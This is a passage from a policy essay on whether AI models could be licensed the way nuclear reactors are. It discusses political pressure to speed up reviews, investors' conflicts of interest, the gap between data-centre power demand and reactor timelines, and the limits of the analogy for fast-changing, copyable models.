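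The same competition has limited the review of AI models. *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution working paper (Koonin 2026), recounts that Trump withdrew a more ambitious draft of his June 2026 order on AI testing, saying he did not want to get in the way of American leadership. If officials believe that losing a month could make the country lose an existential race, they can use that belief to justify shortening any review, of a reactor or a model.

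Some of the people pressing for speed have money at stake. According to ProPublica, Andreessen and fellow investor Peter Thiel are influential Trump supporters with nuclear investments. Both have also invested in AI companies, so they could profit from faster reactor approvals and from the absence of AI licensing. Leaders of nuclear startups saw drafts of Trump's 2025 nuclear orders and could suggest edits. Guerra and Khlaaf see a conflict of interest in AI labs' investments in the nuclear companies they plan to buy power from. These interests don't make Andreessen's argument wrong, but they are a reason to weigh his account of the NRC like any investor's account of a regulator.

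Faster licensing will do little for AI's immediate needs. Martin and Kelly cite a forecast that the world's data centers will use as much electricity as Japan by 2030, or roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours a year. The three plants that received construction permits in 2026 would together produce less than 8 terawatt-hours a year, and the first is not due to finish construction until 2031. AI Now Institute's *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations* puts the time to develop a nuclear plant at ten to twenty years. Cutting a review from 42 months to 18 would save two of those years. That could still be worthwhile, since demand will continue after 2030 and later plants can reuse an approved design, but it is a poor reason to proceed with a safety question unanswered.

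### Where the comparison fails

Much of the writing about AI and nuclear technology concerns weapons, and its conclusions don't automatically apply to reactor licensing. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, object that treating AI as a threat on the scale of nuclear weapons distorts the debate over regulation. Koonin writes that international inspectors can look for enrichment plants and count nuclear material, but anyone can copy a model's weights in seconds, and training a model looks much like other computing from outside. This is a serious problem for a treaty but matters less for a domestic license, because a few well-known companies build most frontier models, and Koonin accepts that domestic oversight can make such companies more accountable.

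Copying still weakens a license for an AI model in a way that has no parallel for reactors. If someone steals an unapproved model, or a foreign developer publishes an equally capable one, people can download and use it whatever the regulator decides.

AI models also change more often than reactors. Ball wrote in 2025 that developers were updating them almost weekly, which is one reason he would regulate companies rather than models. The NRC completed 355 license amendments in the year to June 2026 for about 95 reactors, or nearly four per reactor. If every update required a review, a model updated weekly would need about 14 times as many. An AI regulator would have to let developers make minor changes without approval, as the NRC does for reactor owners, but minor changes are harder to identify in advance for a model than for a reactor.

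A reactor also has one main purpose, and engineers agree on what counts as a severe accident. Ball doubts that a regulator could write equally clear safety claims for a system that people use for legal advice, biology and programming. A regulator could limit itself to a few catastrophic outcomes, as Tegmark suggests, but nobody has decades of failure data from which to calculate their probability.

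The lack of data does not by itself rule out licensing. When the Atomic Energy Commission considered Fermi 1 in 1956, its advisers had too little information to be sure the reactor was safe, and the first major study of accident probabilities was almost 20 years away. The government licensed reactors anyway, relying on engineering judgment, safety margins and containment buildings. Frontier AI is closer to that stage than to the nuclear industry of 2026, except that its developers have no agreed equivalent of a containment building.
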